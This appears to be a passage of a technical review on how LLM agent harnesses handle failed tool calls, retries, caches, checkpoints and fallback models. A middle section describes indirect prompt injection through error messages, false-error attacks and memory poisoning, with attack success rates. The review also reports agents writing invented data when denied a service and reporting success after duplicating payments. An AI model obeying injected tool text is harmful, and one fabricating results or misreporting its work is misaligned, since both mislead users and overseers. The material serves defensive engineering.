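The average gains are 14.2 points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. A harness that knew the exact kind of every fault gained another 16.8 and 18.5 points, even though it put its guidance in the tool message, which is usually the weaker position. Knowing what went wrong may therefore matter more than where the harness puts the guidance.

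The note made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet (−1.1 points for the smaller models, +0.5 for the larger). Loud/Quiet scores the final state after a task with several user turns, and one better step may not change that state. The software also treats a missing tool as ambiguous and adds no note in that case.

The note helped most clearly in a small test with a coding agent that was denied access to its data service. The agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the note and in 7 of 12 without it. In the other 5, it wrote a result file with invented data.

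More capable models also benefit from advice about failures. Zhu and colleagues added a prompt that warned of tool failures and outlined how to recover. On ToolMaze, the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, since overtaken by newer models, rose from 49.0% to 75.5% on temporary errors and from 27.0% to 39.5% on permanent ones. When a tool returned a wrong value once without reporting an error, success rose from 5.8% to 27.8%. A retry policy can't respond to such a value until a check detects it.

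### Presenting a mistake as someone else's

Part of the note's effect may come from the role it appears under. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They then repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool response or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 model-task combinations, at least one of these external roles made the model significantly more likely to point out the error, with gains of 23 to 93 points. Repeating the claim within the model's own reasoning barely helped.

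The best role varied. Llama-3.3-70B never flagged a wrong sum in its own reasoning, but it flagged 87% of wrong sums when they were presented as memories and only 3% when they were presented as tool responses. This fits Woo and colleagues' finding that guidance often works better in a user message than in a tool message, although Chen and colleagues studied false claims rather than failed calls.

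The change made errors visible without making final answers significantly more accurate, because the models often recomputed the right value without mentioning the wrong one. Visible errors are more useful to someone auditing the agent's logs than to the customer. The change also has a risk. Models rarely accepted false claims from an external role, but a one-sentence instruction to treat the memory as true raised Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate from 3.3% to 70%. A harness can report that a call failed, but it shouldn't instruct the model to trust everything in the note, especially error text that an outsider may have written.

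### Should the harness keep failures or clear them?

In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Ji (2025) draws on building the agent Manus to argue that failed actions and their errors should stay in the transcript as evidence, because a model that sees them becomes less likely to try something similar. He also wants the transcript to be append-only so that the prefix cache keeps working. At the prices he gives for Claude Sonnet, cached input cost a tenth as much as uncached input. However, he reports no measurements of recovery, and he warns that models imitate patterns in their context. When Manus reviewed a batch of 20 résumés, it tended to repeat similar actions because the transcript was full of them.

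Yang takes the opposite view and calls clearing the context before a retry "always beneficial". Yang estimates that clearing it would let Verdent's agent solve 21% more tasks with the same number of attempts, but this figure comes from the restart formula, which ignores differences in task difficulty.

These positions conflict less once we look at the conditions behind them. Decoding explains Gumaan's result for deletion. With greedy decoding and an unchanged transcript, a clean restart can help only if something outside the model has changed, such as the database coming back. With sampled decoding, the model draws its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a clean restart can produce a different call, though it may take several tries. If the model writes the failed call 80% of the time, three clean retries have a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of producing at least one different call.

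**Model size** probably matters too. Woo and colleagues calculated the corrective gain for most of their models. It averaged +0.45 nats per token in the smaller group and +0.52 in the larger one, and recording the failure made the call more likely in only about 12% of cases. Gumaan's figure was −1.03. His trend line reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, though he warns against relying on it, but Woo and colleagues' smaller group had a positive average at 3 to 35 billion.

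But the two sets of tests also used different calls. After a temporary error, the failed call is the correct one, and a capable model probably gave it a high probability from the start, so that probability could not rise much. A positive gain is also the wrong outcome here, because the agent should repeat the call.

The **type of material** matters. A failed tool call is short and comes with an external signal that it failed, while wrong reasoning can run for pages without any sign of where it went wrong. In the contextual-drag tests, such drafts could lower accuracy considerably. It makes sense to remove the draft but keep whatever showed that it was wrong.

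The last condition is whether the error contains **information the next attempt needs**. The agent needs a message like "Order numbers may contain only digits" to fix its call, and has to guess if the harness deletes it. A 503 contains no information about how to write the call, so the harness can remove it once the database responds again.

Avoiding reprocessing is a weaker reason to keep failures than Ji suggests, at least right after the failure, because deleting the latest exchange leaves everything before it in the prefix cache. In Woo and colleagues' recorded sessions, the model reprocessed a median of 1,081 tokens when the harness kept the failure and added a note, and 965 when it replaced the failure with a note. Deleting a failure from 20 steps ago requires more reprocessing, because the model must also reprocess the steps that followed it.

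### Writing a useful description

If the harness replaces a failed attempt, the agent itself is a poor choice to write the replacement, judging by *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), which had agents summarise their failures on a puzzle about unscrewing bolts before they tried again. In all 24 summaries, the agents blamed execution or observation, such as a missing screenshot. None identified the real cause, running out of free holes, or proposed a different plan. In 15 summaries, they told the next attempt to continue or retest the failed one. The agents' records often ended before the final dead end, which may explain some of the misdiagnoses.

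A program can instead copy facts from the tool or the tests. In their bug-fixing test, Ye and colleagues tried a version that lists the final status, the failing tests, up to 30 lines of errors, and the files that the failed attempt changed. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a similar record that grows with each restart, so the ninth attempt receives the results of the previous eight. This record includes the requirement that failed, the feedback on it, and any requirements the agent had met and then broken.

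Old failures can also take up space without helping. In *CEDAR* (2026), a system for data-science agents, the history contains only code that ran successfully. If the latest code failed, the harness adds the end of its error message, usually the part that identifies the problem most precisely. But that part may quote the failed line, which could bring back, in a small model, some of the copying that leaving out failed code was meant to prevent.

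### Decision table for the order lookup

The table applies these findings to the shop. It assumes that the lookup only reads data, so repeating it is safe. The last row covers mistakes that raise no tool error.

| Kind of error | Example | What the next attempt should see | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | The database returns 503 | The original request, without the error | The harness repeats the same call after a wait, a limited number of times |
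| Fixable | The tool rejects "#48213" | The call, the error, and a new message with the required format | The agent calls again with "48213" |
| Unrecoverable | The database refuses access (403) | The call, the error, and a new message telling the agent to stop | The agent tells the customer, and the harness refuses further lookups |
| Ambiguous | The tool cannot find the order (404) | The call and the error, without advice to retry | The agent asks the customer to check the number |
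| Wrong reasoning | The agent gives the dispatch date as the delivery date | The original request and the result of the check, without the wrong draft | The agent works out the answer again |

For transient errors, the harness should retry the call itself because many models don't retry when they should. If every retry fails, the agent has to tell the customer that the order system is down, and the harness should record when the lookup failed. When she writes "Any news?" in the afternoon, the harness can replace the old error and apology with a timestamped line, such as "lookup failed at 09:10; status now unknown", and run the lookup again before the model answers.

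For fixable errors, a team using a model with fewer than about 2 billion parameters should try replacing the failed call with a description of it. This is also worth doing for any model that has just repeated a call the tool rejected. The description needs to include the required format, because "attempt 1 failed" alone doesn't indicate that the "#" should be dropped.

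## Keeping attacker-supplied text out of later attempts

An error message helps the next attempt because it comes from the tool that failed, but an outsider may have written part of it. A lookup can return a delivery note that a courier typed, and many errors quote the value that caused them. If an attacker puts instructions in such text and the model follows them, the attack is called an *indirect prompt injection*. The attack can continue into later attempts because the harness saves the failed step and sends it to the model again.

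*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) gives three conditions for an attack to cross from one session to another. The attacker's influence has to persist in stored state, enter the model's input in a later session, and then change what the agent does. The original wording does not have to survive. Blocking a harmful action prevents only the third condition, and only on that occasion.

### A blocked refund in the shop

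Suppose the shop has added the refund tool, and outside couriers can type notes into order records. The note on order 48213 contains an instruction to pay a refund into the attacker's account. The note is longer than the lookup tool allows, so the lookup fails with an error message that quotes the note.

| Step | What happens | Where the attacker's text is afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool returns the error | Transcript |
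| 2 | The checkpointer saves the step | Transcript and checkpoint |
| 3 | The model requests the refund, and **a permission check blocks it** | Still in both, along with a refused call that contains the attacker's account number |
| 4 | The harness retries with the history kept | In the model's input again |
| 5 | The customer writes "Any news?" and the harness loads the thread | In the model's input again |
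| 6 | The agent saves a lesson about delivery notes and refunds | Long-term memory, perhaps in a namespace that all customers' conversations search |

The block at step 3 stops the payment but leaves the text in storage. The model could still act on it in any later request, perhaps in a way the check doesn't cover, such as sending the customer to a fake payment page. A clean restart clears the transcript, but the order record still contains the note, so the next lookup returns it.

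### Instructions in error messages

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, tested fake errors on agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting agents to tools. Their attacker runs the tool server and so controls everything the tool returns. In the false-error attack, the tool returns an error message instead of its result, saying that the agent must first do something unrelated, such as end a process on the user's computer. The researchers then checked the workspace to see whether the agent had complied.

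The attack succeeded in 39.2% of cases on average across ten models, from 1.3% with GPT-5 to 85.3% with DeepSeek-V3.1. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the average is a poor guide to current ones. A low success rate through error messages may not extend to other routes, since GPT-5 complied in 48.9% of cases when the instruction was in the tool's description. The shop's courier also has much less control than this attacker, because the courier can fill in only one field.

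Fake errors can also target fallbacks. *Risky-Bench* (2026) uses fabricated failure logs to push agents into unsafe alternatives. In a test concerning bank details, one such log reports a payment error and a need for manual verification. The harness should therefore choose fallbacks only from its own list, not from advice in the error.

### Why restating an error adds risk

The new user message that helps agents recover also moves text written by a tool into a role with more authority. Woo and colleagues mention this risk but did not evaluate it. In the shop, a note about the refused refund would include the call's arguments, so the attacker's account number would be repeated in a user message.

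Some indirect evidence suggests that the role matters. In tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues, text posing as a user message was more effective than the false error on six of the ten models, even though it arrived in a tool result. Text in a real user message would already have the user role.

In Woo and colleagues' software, the exposure is brief because the note exists only in the rewritten request, and the next request shows the failure in its original form. The exposure would last if a harness saved the note in the transcript. It is safer for the harness to write the whole note itself, using the tool's name, the kind of error and the required format from the tool's definition. The raw error, if the model needs it, stays in the tool message. Woo and colleagues tested only notes that quoted the error, so how well this version works is unknown.

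### Poisoned memories of past attempts

Long-term memory can carry an attacker's text into conversations unrelated to the failed attempt. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added an instruction to a single tool result in an agent's first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. The attacker could change nothing else. The table shows results, in per cent, for GPT-5.6-Luna on 93 series of tasks in banking, travel, office work and the chat service Slack.

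| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Runs that obeyed it at once | Later tasks that retrieved it | Runs that obeyed it in a later session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 25.3 | 89.8 | 45.7 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 23.1 | 33.4 | 24.7 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 24.2 | 64.9 | 16.7 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 21.0 | 56.7 | 14.5 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 23.1 | 86.2 | 38.7 |

"Stored" includes paraphrases and fragments. At least 39% of the runs with Mem0, and at least 73% with each of the others, stored the text even though the immediate attack failed. These minimums assume that every run that obeyed the text immediately also stored it.

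Testing only the session in which the attacker's text arrives can greatly understate the risk. When the researchers tuned the text to each memory system, agents using Graphiti obeyed it in that session in 4.3% of runs, but in a later session in 30.1%. Agents using A-MEM obeyed it in a later session in 71.0% of runs. In longer mixed series that began with about 50 harmless conversations already in memory, no agent using Letta obeyed the text later, while agents using Memora did in 45.2% of runs.

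An attacker can also forge the record of an attempt that never took place. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) wrote false accounts of past successes, formatted them like the agents' own records, and put them in content the agents would read, such as documents and emails. The attacker had no direct access to the agents' memory. With both agents running on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, OpenClaw saved the forged record in 31.7% of cases and HERMES in 73.3%. A saved record influenced a later session in 11.7% of cases on OpenClaw and 35.5% on HERMES, so the whole attack worked about 4% of the time on OpenClaw and 26% on HERMES.

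Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in design. HERMES saves to memory more freely than OpenClaw and loads its memory into the standing instructions at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw consults its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. HERMES also writes reusable procedures from completed work, and recovering from an error is one of the triggers. If a retry succeeded after the agent followed hostile advice, that advice could become part of a procedure. HERMES then treats steps that run without an error as validated, which can entrench the advice. In the tests, planted procedures entered memory in 58.3% of cases.

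The user may not notice anything wrong. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), an imported note changes the default recipient for expense summaries. In a later session, the agent completes a routine summary as asked but addresses it to the wrong company.

### No study isolates the retry

None of these studies blocks an attack and then compares retries with and without the hostile text. The closest experiment is in *Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, 2026), where the attacker can write part of a web page, such as a product description. The agent reads the page during one task, stores a full record of that task, and retrieves the record during a later task on another website. The researchers counted how often the agent took the attacker's action, for example posting a fake review, across about 280 pairs of tasks. They inserted the text directly into the stored records,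 so the rates don't account for the chance that an agent fails to store or retrieve it.

One version of the attacker's text applied only if the agent's actions were failing. On working websites, GPT-5-mini obeyed it in 3.6% of cases. When the researchers dropped 40% of clicks, reversed scrolling and scrambled typed text, the rate rose to 32.5%. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 6.4% to 23.4%, while the rates for two of the three Qwen models rose by only 0.7 percentage points.

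Zou and colleagues conclude that agents under stress are easier to manipulate. Their data don't establish this, because the attacker's text told the agent to obey if its actions failed, and they report no results under faults for other versions of the text. They also raised the step limit from 15 to 37, which gave the agent more opportunities to obey. The result is still a warning for anyone testing a retry policy, since hostile text can have no effect until a failure occurs.

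Another version was worded as a recovery notice after a critical error. GPT-5.2 followed it in 22.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% for a plain instruction. A harness that sends real recovery notices should make sure that the model can't mistake tool text for one.

A team can run the missing comparison with a harmless instruction in place of an attacker's text, such as a request to call a dummy tool. It would block the first dummy call, then randomly assign each retry to receive the full transcript, a labelled transcript or one with the instruction removed. It would count further dummy calls to measure the risk and completed tasks to measure how much the protection interferes with the agent's work.

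### Typed error codes

The lookup can return a code from a fixed list, such as `NOTE_TOO_LONG`, and write the full error to a log that the model never reads. The code can't contain an attacker's instructions, so this measure doesn't depend on recognising an attack. It covers only errors, so a successful lookup could still return the note.

The codes need enough detail to be useful. Woo and colleagues cite an audit of MCP servers by Mehan (2026) in which typed fields flagged 18 of 21 deliberately triggered failures but never gave a cause or a fix. In the shop, the harness could store a fixed explanation for each code.

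None of the studies here tests typed error codes against hostile text. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) tests a related idea, in which the agent receives data that a parser extracts from a tool's result instead of the raw text. It used three open-weight models on AgentDojo, a benchmark with instructions planted in tool results.

### Source labels and quarantine

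A source label records who could have written each stored item. The harness should keep the label in a field separate from the item's text, because an attacker could imitate a label inside the text. Anything derived from the item needs the same label, including summaries and calls that the model made after reading it. In the shop example, the courier's note, the refused refund and the saved lesson would all carry the label "outside text".

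When the permission check refuses a call, the harness can use the labels to find what may have caused the call. It moves the refused call and any recent outside text into quarantine, which auditors can read but the model can't. It replaces them with a line it writes itself, such as "attempt 1 stopped: refund not permitted". Harmless mistakes also lead to refusals, so some useful data will end up in quarantine. Dash and colleagues propose both source tracking and quarantine for memories but test neither.

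Cleaning up afterwards is harder, because hostile text can produce new entries. In the untuned tests by Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 18% to 40% of the later sessions that retrieved hostile text got at least some of it from entries written or changed after the original attack. Deleting the original entry would have left these in place. *memorywire* (2026), a common format for memory operations, therefore logs every write, so that an auditor can trace an entry to the call that created it. Its recovery tool deletes planted entries and sets aside those mixed up with legitimate ones for human review. *MemSecBench* (2026) counts a repair as failed if it leaves hostile content behind or removes good memories.

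### Resuming from before the hostile input

Loading the latest checkpoint after a blocked action brings back the hostile text. The harness should instead return to the last checkpoint before the lookup. It must also exclude or clean the courier's note, or the repeated lookup will return it again. Restoring a checkpoint does not undo actions that have already taken effect outside the agent, such as sent emails.

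Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, tested a version that keeps the useful part of the tool result:

1. After a tool returns, the harness restores a snapshot of the state at that point.
2. It reruns the agent's next decision with and without the instructions in the tool result, holding the user's request and everything else fixed. The reruns have no outside effects.
3. If the refund request disappears when the instructions do, it probably came from the tool result and not from the customer.
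4. The harness removes the instructions, keeps the facts and continues from the cleaned state.

The full method also varies the user's request and compares results over several tool returns, to catch influence that builds up slowly. On AgentDojo, with three models and three families of attack, no attack succeeded. Against the best rival defence on each model, 1.5% to 7.3% of attacks succeeded. Agents still completed 76.1% of tasks under attack, and the false-alarm rate on harmless runs was 2.1% to 5.2%. These figures come from live runs and don't cover an old checkpoint that a harness loads hours later, although the same check could run then.

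### Checks before a memory is written

Filters built to detect prompt injection catch only some memory attacks. Dash and colleagues tested four of them, with these results in per cent:

| Filter | All attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | Open attacks caught | Disguised attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3 | 0.3 | 51.7 | 18.3 |
| DataFilter | 23.0 | 53.3 | 28.9 | 10.7 |
| CommandSans | 52.3 | 45.0 | 68.3 | 28.3 |
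| PromptArmor | 67.7 | 1.0 | 84.4 | 42.5 |

Open attacks contain detectable patterns, such as a command to remember something. Disguised attacks look like ordinary facts, past records or procedures, so the forged successes are disguised attacks. Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its overall rate to 47.7%, and adapting PromptArmor lowered its rate to 61.6%.

According to Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, *MemPoison* by Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) shows that filters checking each entry on its own can also admit records that become harmful only in combination or after a later trigger. Having a model rate each memory's trustworthiness can fail too. Promptfoo's *Agent Persistent Memory Poisoning*, a catalogue entry based on a 2026 paper, describes attacks in which Gemini 2.0 Flash gave planted memories a perfect trust score because they came with a justification.

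The entry recommends checking a proposed memory against a trusted database instead of relying on the model's confidence. The shop could go further and never take payment details from memory. It could also let the agent save only what customers say about their own preferences, and nothing from a blocked attempt. Results from Dash and colleagues also suggest that caution helps. Across the attack types they tried on each agent, the more cautious OpenClaw stored 34.3% of the attacks and HERMES stored 66.7%, though the two agents also differ in other ways.

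### Flaws in checkpoint and cache storage

An attacker who can change stored state directly doesn't need to inject text through a tool result. *Context manipulation attacks* points out that web agents often keep their memory on the user's device or with a third-party application, where it is easier to corrupt than on a central server.

Loading stored state can also run an attacker's code. LangGraph saves a checkpoint by turning the agent's state into bytes (serialisation) and resumes by rebuilding the state from them (deserialisation). If the loader will rebuild any Python object, malicious bytes can make it run the attacker's code. Three advisories describe flaws of this kind.

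GitLab's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025) covers a vulnerability in versions of the `langgraph-checkpoint` package before 3.0. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, LangGraph normally saved data in a format called msgpack, but switched to a JSON mode with an unsafe loader if invalid Unicode characters made the save fail. An attacker who could get a suitable payload saved in that mode might therefore run code without direct access to the database. Version 3.0 stops the loader from rebuilding custom objects saved this way.

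OSV's *GHSA-mhr3-j7m5-c7c9* (2026) describes a similar fallback in LangGraph's cache, which could switch to pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program loads it. An attacker needs write access to the cache, for example through a poorly protected Redis server, and LangGraph leaves caching off by default. Version 4.0.0 disabled the pickle fallback by default.

The most recent advisory, GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026), again concerns JSON checkpoints. Someone who can alter the stored bytes may be able to run code when LangGraph loads them. GitLab calls this a defence-in-depth issue because the attacker must already have access to the store. Anyone auditing a LangGraph system should check the installed version against all three advisories and find out which accounts can write to the checkpoint and cache stores. Updating won't remove the courier's note, because it is ordinary text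 that loads as intended.

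## Preventing retries and fallback models from storing bad answers

Retries and fallbacks also write to the cache, so it can fill with bad answers even without an attacker. The shop's cache stores only the agent's final answers, but many teams instead cache each model response at a *gateway*, a service between the harness and the model providers. A gateway can store a response before the harness has checked it.

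### A retry that gets the old answer back

Suppose the shop moves its cache to a gateway. The agent tells a customer that she can return a coat within 60 days, but the limit is 30. The harness checks the answer against the returns policy, rejects it and makes a clean restart. The restart sends the same request, so the gateway returns the cached 60-day answer without running the model, and every further retry gets that answer too.

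A team can run into this without having set up a cache. DSPy, a framework for programming with language models, turns on an in-memory and an on-disk cache by default. The signs of a cached answer are identical text, a much faster response and, if DSPy is tracking usage, a usage figure of `None`.

If a retry keeps the failed exchange in the transcript, its key in an exact-match cache changes, so the cache doesn't return the old answer. A semantic cache may still return it, because the request with the error added is close in meaning to the original. *Caching*, a page in the documentation for the widely used gateway LiteLLM, warns that semantic caching "goes badly wrong on agentic traffic".

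The harness can fix this by skipping the cache lookup on every retry. DSPy skips the lookup if the call has a new `rollout_id` and a temperature above zero (temperature controls how random the model's output is). In GPTCache, a higher temperature makes a skip more likely, but only the maximum of 2 guarantees one. The harness should also delete the rejected answer, or the next customer will still read "60 days". LiteLLM puts a cached answer's key in a response header, and the harness can send that key to LiteLLM's delete endpoint.

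### A retry that still writes to the cache

With `cache_skip=True`, GPTCache skips the lookup and sends the request straight to the model, but it still saves the result. If the retry produces "90 days", other customers can retrieve that answer even if the harness rejects it a moment later. A wrong cache entry created at the time of a retry is the sign of this problem.

The names of the settings are easy to misread. In LiteLLM and in DeltaLLM, a smaller gateway, `no-cache` skips only the lookup.

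| Software | Skips the lookup but still writes | Skips both |
|---|---|---|
| GPTCache | `cache_skip=True` | `cache_enable_func` |
| LiteLLM | `no-cache` | `no-cache` together with `no-store` |
| DeltaLLM | `no-cache` | `cache: false` |
| DSPy | New `rollout_id`, temperature above zero | Turning off its caches |

A retry should skip both, and the harness should store the answer itself once it has passed the check.

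A deleted bad answer can return if the cache has two levels. GPTCache's *How to better configure your cache* explains that GPTCache writes each new answer to both levels and copies any answer it finds in the second level into the first. If the harness deletes the answer from the first level only, the next matching request restores it from the second.

Customers shouldn't be able to set cache options such as GPTCache's skip option. Wu, Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker can use it to store a new answer even when an existing entry would have matched.

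### Refusals, timeouts and truncated answers

A cache that stores every response with HTTP status 200, the code for success, will also store failures that look like answers, such as "I can't help with that", an apology for a timeout, or an answer that stops halfway. Customers then receive these responses even when everything is working.

Promptfoo doesn't cache error responses, so a retry can reach the model. NVIDIA's *Response Cache*, the caching guide for its NeMo Relay software, describes a cache that never stores a response that contains an error or has a status such as failed, cancelled or incomplete. However, it can store chat answers that stopped at the token limit, labelled `finish_reason = "length"` or, in Anthropic's format, `stop_reason = "max_tokens"`. Neither rule excludes refusals, which arrive as complete responses without an error.

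Agents are also bad at noticing such responses. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* presents a tool that alters model responses before they reach the agent. It can inject errors and timeouts, empty the answer, cut it to 30% of its length, garble the characters or change the format. The fault can affect the answer text or the tool call, and can occur once, on every call, on 30% of calls or on the first three. Including eight combined faults and nine that vary the position, there are 65 configurations.

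The tests covered five agent systems and four models that have since been replaced by newer ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rates of four systems on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell by 18 to 49 percentage points, averaged over the faults. The success rate of the fifth, a coding agent tested on SWE-bench Pro, fell by less than one point. Agents usually detected errors and timeouts and retried. Truncation did the most harm because the agents passed the shortened text on as normal output. According to AgentChaos, existing diagnosis methods identified truncation in only 4.3% of cases.

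AgentChaos also concludes that architecture determines robustness, on the grounds that the systems rank in the same order on all four models. In its HumanEval figures, however, the order changes between models. MapCoder, which passes work through a fixed sequence of agents, lost the most on every model, but EvoMAC lost the least of the four systems with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with each of the other models.

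These tests measure the damage within one run, but a cache would carry the same truncated answer into later runs. To prevent this, the harness should treat any response that does not end normally as a failure, and check complete answers for refusals. It should also not store an answer, such as the shop's "I cannot reach the order system", from an attempt that ended with an unresolved tool error.

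### A fallback answer under the main model's key

A short outage can affect answers for much longer than it lasts:

1. At 09:00 the shop's main model goes down.
2. At 09:04 a customer asks about returns. The gateway computes the cache key from the name of the main model, fails to reach it, and sends the request to a smaller model.
3. The smaller model gives a wrong answer, and the gateway stores it under the main model's key.
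4. At 09:05 the main model recovers. With an expiry time of one hour, the default in NVIDIA's cache, customers can receive the smaller model's answer until 10:04.

If a fallback model's answers were cached under the primary model's key, bad answers continue after the outage ends. In the logs, the model that produced the answer differs from the model in the cache key.

The gateway should choose the model before it computes the cache key. NVIDIA enforces this order for its router, Switchyard, by rejecting any configuration that would run the cache first. The cache then adds the chosen service's identifier to the key. Without Switchyard, two services that share a provider name also share keys, so NVIDIA recommends giving each its own configuration and namespace. The sample code in LangChain's *GPTCache* keeps a separate cache for each model for a similar reason.

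This order still fails if the gateway detects the outage after it has picked the main model and computed the key. The gateway should therefore write the answer under a key computed from the model that produced it. It can keep reading the main model's stored answers during the outage, since the outage doesn't make them any worse.

### What the fallback model inherits

If the main model fails in the middle of a task, the harness can pass the whole transcript to the fallback model. The main model's text then appears in the assistant role, as if the fallback model had written it. Any wrong drafts in the transcript can cause contextual drag.

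The main model's reasoning may not carry over to the fallback model. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) studied nine models through two API formats and replayed reasoning only where the format supported it. Some requests also identify the earlier conversation only by an ID, such as `previous_response_id`, because the conversation is stored on the provider's servers. Another provider can't look up that ID, so the harness needs its own full copy of the transcript.

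The fallback model also needs a record of which actions have an unknown outcome. If the main model requested a refund and got no response, the fallback model may request it again. None of the studies here switches models mid-task, so how often this happens is unknown.

### Files rolled back, transcript unchanged

Suppose the shop's developers use a coding agent to repair the order lookup. The agent edits the code, runs the tests and records that they pass. A later step fails, and a developer restores the files from before the edit. The transcript still says the tests passed, so the agent may release the broken code. If the tests are rerun, they fail and expose the fault.

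In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) restored randomly chosen checkpoints in 1,735 runs, 347 on each of five systems. The restored parts contradicted each other in 489 runs, all on Hermes (240) or Cline (249), two agents that save files separately from the conversation. Hermes restores the files to the chosen checkpoint but removes only the latest turn of the conversation. Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. The researchers counted contradictions that could change a task's outcome, so fewer tasks may have actually gone wrong.

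LangGraph and CrewAI, another agent framework, avoided these contradictions by leaving files out of their checkpoints. But in 628 of their 694 runs, files or other state that the agent depended on no longer matched the checkpoint. E2B, which saves the files and memory of a whole sandbox together, had neither problem.

The fix is to restore the files and the transcript from the same moment. *AgentRewind* pairs the context before each model call with a commit in a separate git repository. Restoring a checkpoint reverts changed files, brings back deleted ones and removes those the agent created since, though only in the paths the repository tracks. If a harness can restore only the files, it should mark all later test results as out of date and rerun the tests.

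### Repeating a call that had already succeeded

Restoring the whole sandbox doesn't undo a payment, so retrying a refund after a lost response can still pay the customer twice.

A checkpoint can cause the same fault. In a LangGraph test by Wu, Li and colleagues, one step made a payment and then fetched the receipt. The receipt service failed, so LangGraph resumed from the checkpoint before that step and paid again. Saving the checkpoint before paying doesn't solve the problem, because the agent then skips the payment if it crashes in between. The researchers injected a failure between the action and the checkpoint in 96 workflows. Recovery went wrong in 90 when the agent acted first and in 93 when it saved first.

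The standard remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label for one intended action that the harness sends with the request. The service carries out the action for each key at most once and answers repeated requests with the original result. In a study of 25,930 runs, Li tested the effect of these keys in LIMBO, a sandbox of six simulated services. The table shows how often, in per cent, four of the models duplicated an action.

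| Fault | Few services accept keys | Every write accepts a key | The harness also attaches the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout after the action took effect | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| HTTP 500 after the action took effect | 21 | 6 | 0 |
| Timeout, action takes effect 90 seconds later | 61 | 9 | 7 |
| Timeout halfway through a batch | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Network delivers the request twice | 74 | 7 | 0 |

The six strongest models almost never duplicated an action after a simple lost response (0.5%), because they checked the service before retrying. When the action took effect later, they duplicated it 56% of the time. Li proves that no amount of checking can fully solve this case. Suppose a refund request times out. Either it never reached the bank, or the bank will process it after the agent has stopped waiting. Until the bank processes it, every check gives the same result in both cases. To guarantee the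 refund in the first case, the agent must resend the request, but in the second case this pays the customer twice. If both requests carry the same key, the bank pays only once.

Waiting works only if the delay has a short, known limit. With delays of up to two hours, waiting up to an hour before checking gave the right result in 84% of runs. When the harness attached a key to every write, 94% of runs gave the right result, at an average of 1.5 minutes per run.

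When the layer below the model automatically retried timeouts and server errors up to three times, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. A harness should therefore limit such retries to read-only calls and calls with an idempotency key.

The idempotency key has to stay the same across retries. None of the 432 repeated requests that reused the original key after a late action caused a duplicate. In another 56 repeats, the first request had no key, and 68% of these repeats caused a duplicate. Two models changed the key when they retried, for example by adding "-retry1", and both duplicated the action. The harness should create the key before the first call, save it in the checkpoint, and reuse it for every retry, resumed run and fallback model.

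Some ways of computing the key break this rule. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, use

k = hash(agent ID, action type, payload, time period).

If the harness recomputes k for a retry, the key changes when a fallback agent has a different ID or the retry falls in the next time period. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes keys from selected input fields and returns the first result when a key repeats within 24 hours. If the shop selected only the order number and the amount, a customer who returned two equally priced items from one order would get only one refund. Creating a new identifier for each intended action avoids both problems.

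Where a service accepts no keys, checking before a retry still helps. Mansoor and colleagues tested this on two simulated office tasks, in 300 runs with one model. At the highest fault level, checking cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. This comparison overstates the benefit, because the baseline prompt told the agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys. The printed algorithm is also flawed, because with the study's limit of one retry, it reports failure after the retry without reading the result. This could prompt the agent to act again.

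Preventing duplicates also doesn't establish whether the action happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) injected crashes and other faults into an agent's tool calls. In 200 crash and replay cases, the full system repeated no actions, while each simpler version repeated 117. When Xu switched off the step that checks the target system for the outcome, nothing ran twice, but the outcome remained unknown in all 100 cases where the crash came after the action. The full system handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version, so a team may want to reserve it for actions such as refunds.

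The agent's own report is an unreliable way to detect this fault. In Li's tests, agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action. An auditor therefore has to compare the bank's payment records with the refunds the shop intended to make.

### A rule for writing to the cache

This pseudocode stores an answer only after the harness has checked it:

```
function store_if_safe(attempt):
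    if attempt.ending != NORMAL:
        return    # error, timeout or truncated answer
    if attempt.has_unresolved_error:
        return    # for example, the order lookup failed
    if attempt.changed_outside_state:
        return    # for example, the agent paid a refund
    if not passes_check(attempt.original_request, attempt.answer):
        return    # refusal or wrong answer

    partition = hash(attempt.namespace,
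                     attempt.model_that_answered,
                     attempt.configuration)
    cache.write(partition, attempt.original_request, attempt.answer)
```

The configuration includes the standing instructions, the tool definitions and settings such as temperature. A semantic cache has to match the partition exactly, separately from the similarity score, because adding the model's name to the query text would barely change the embedding.

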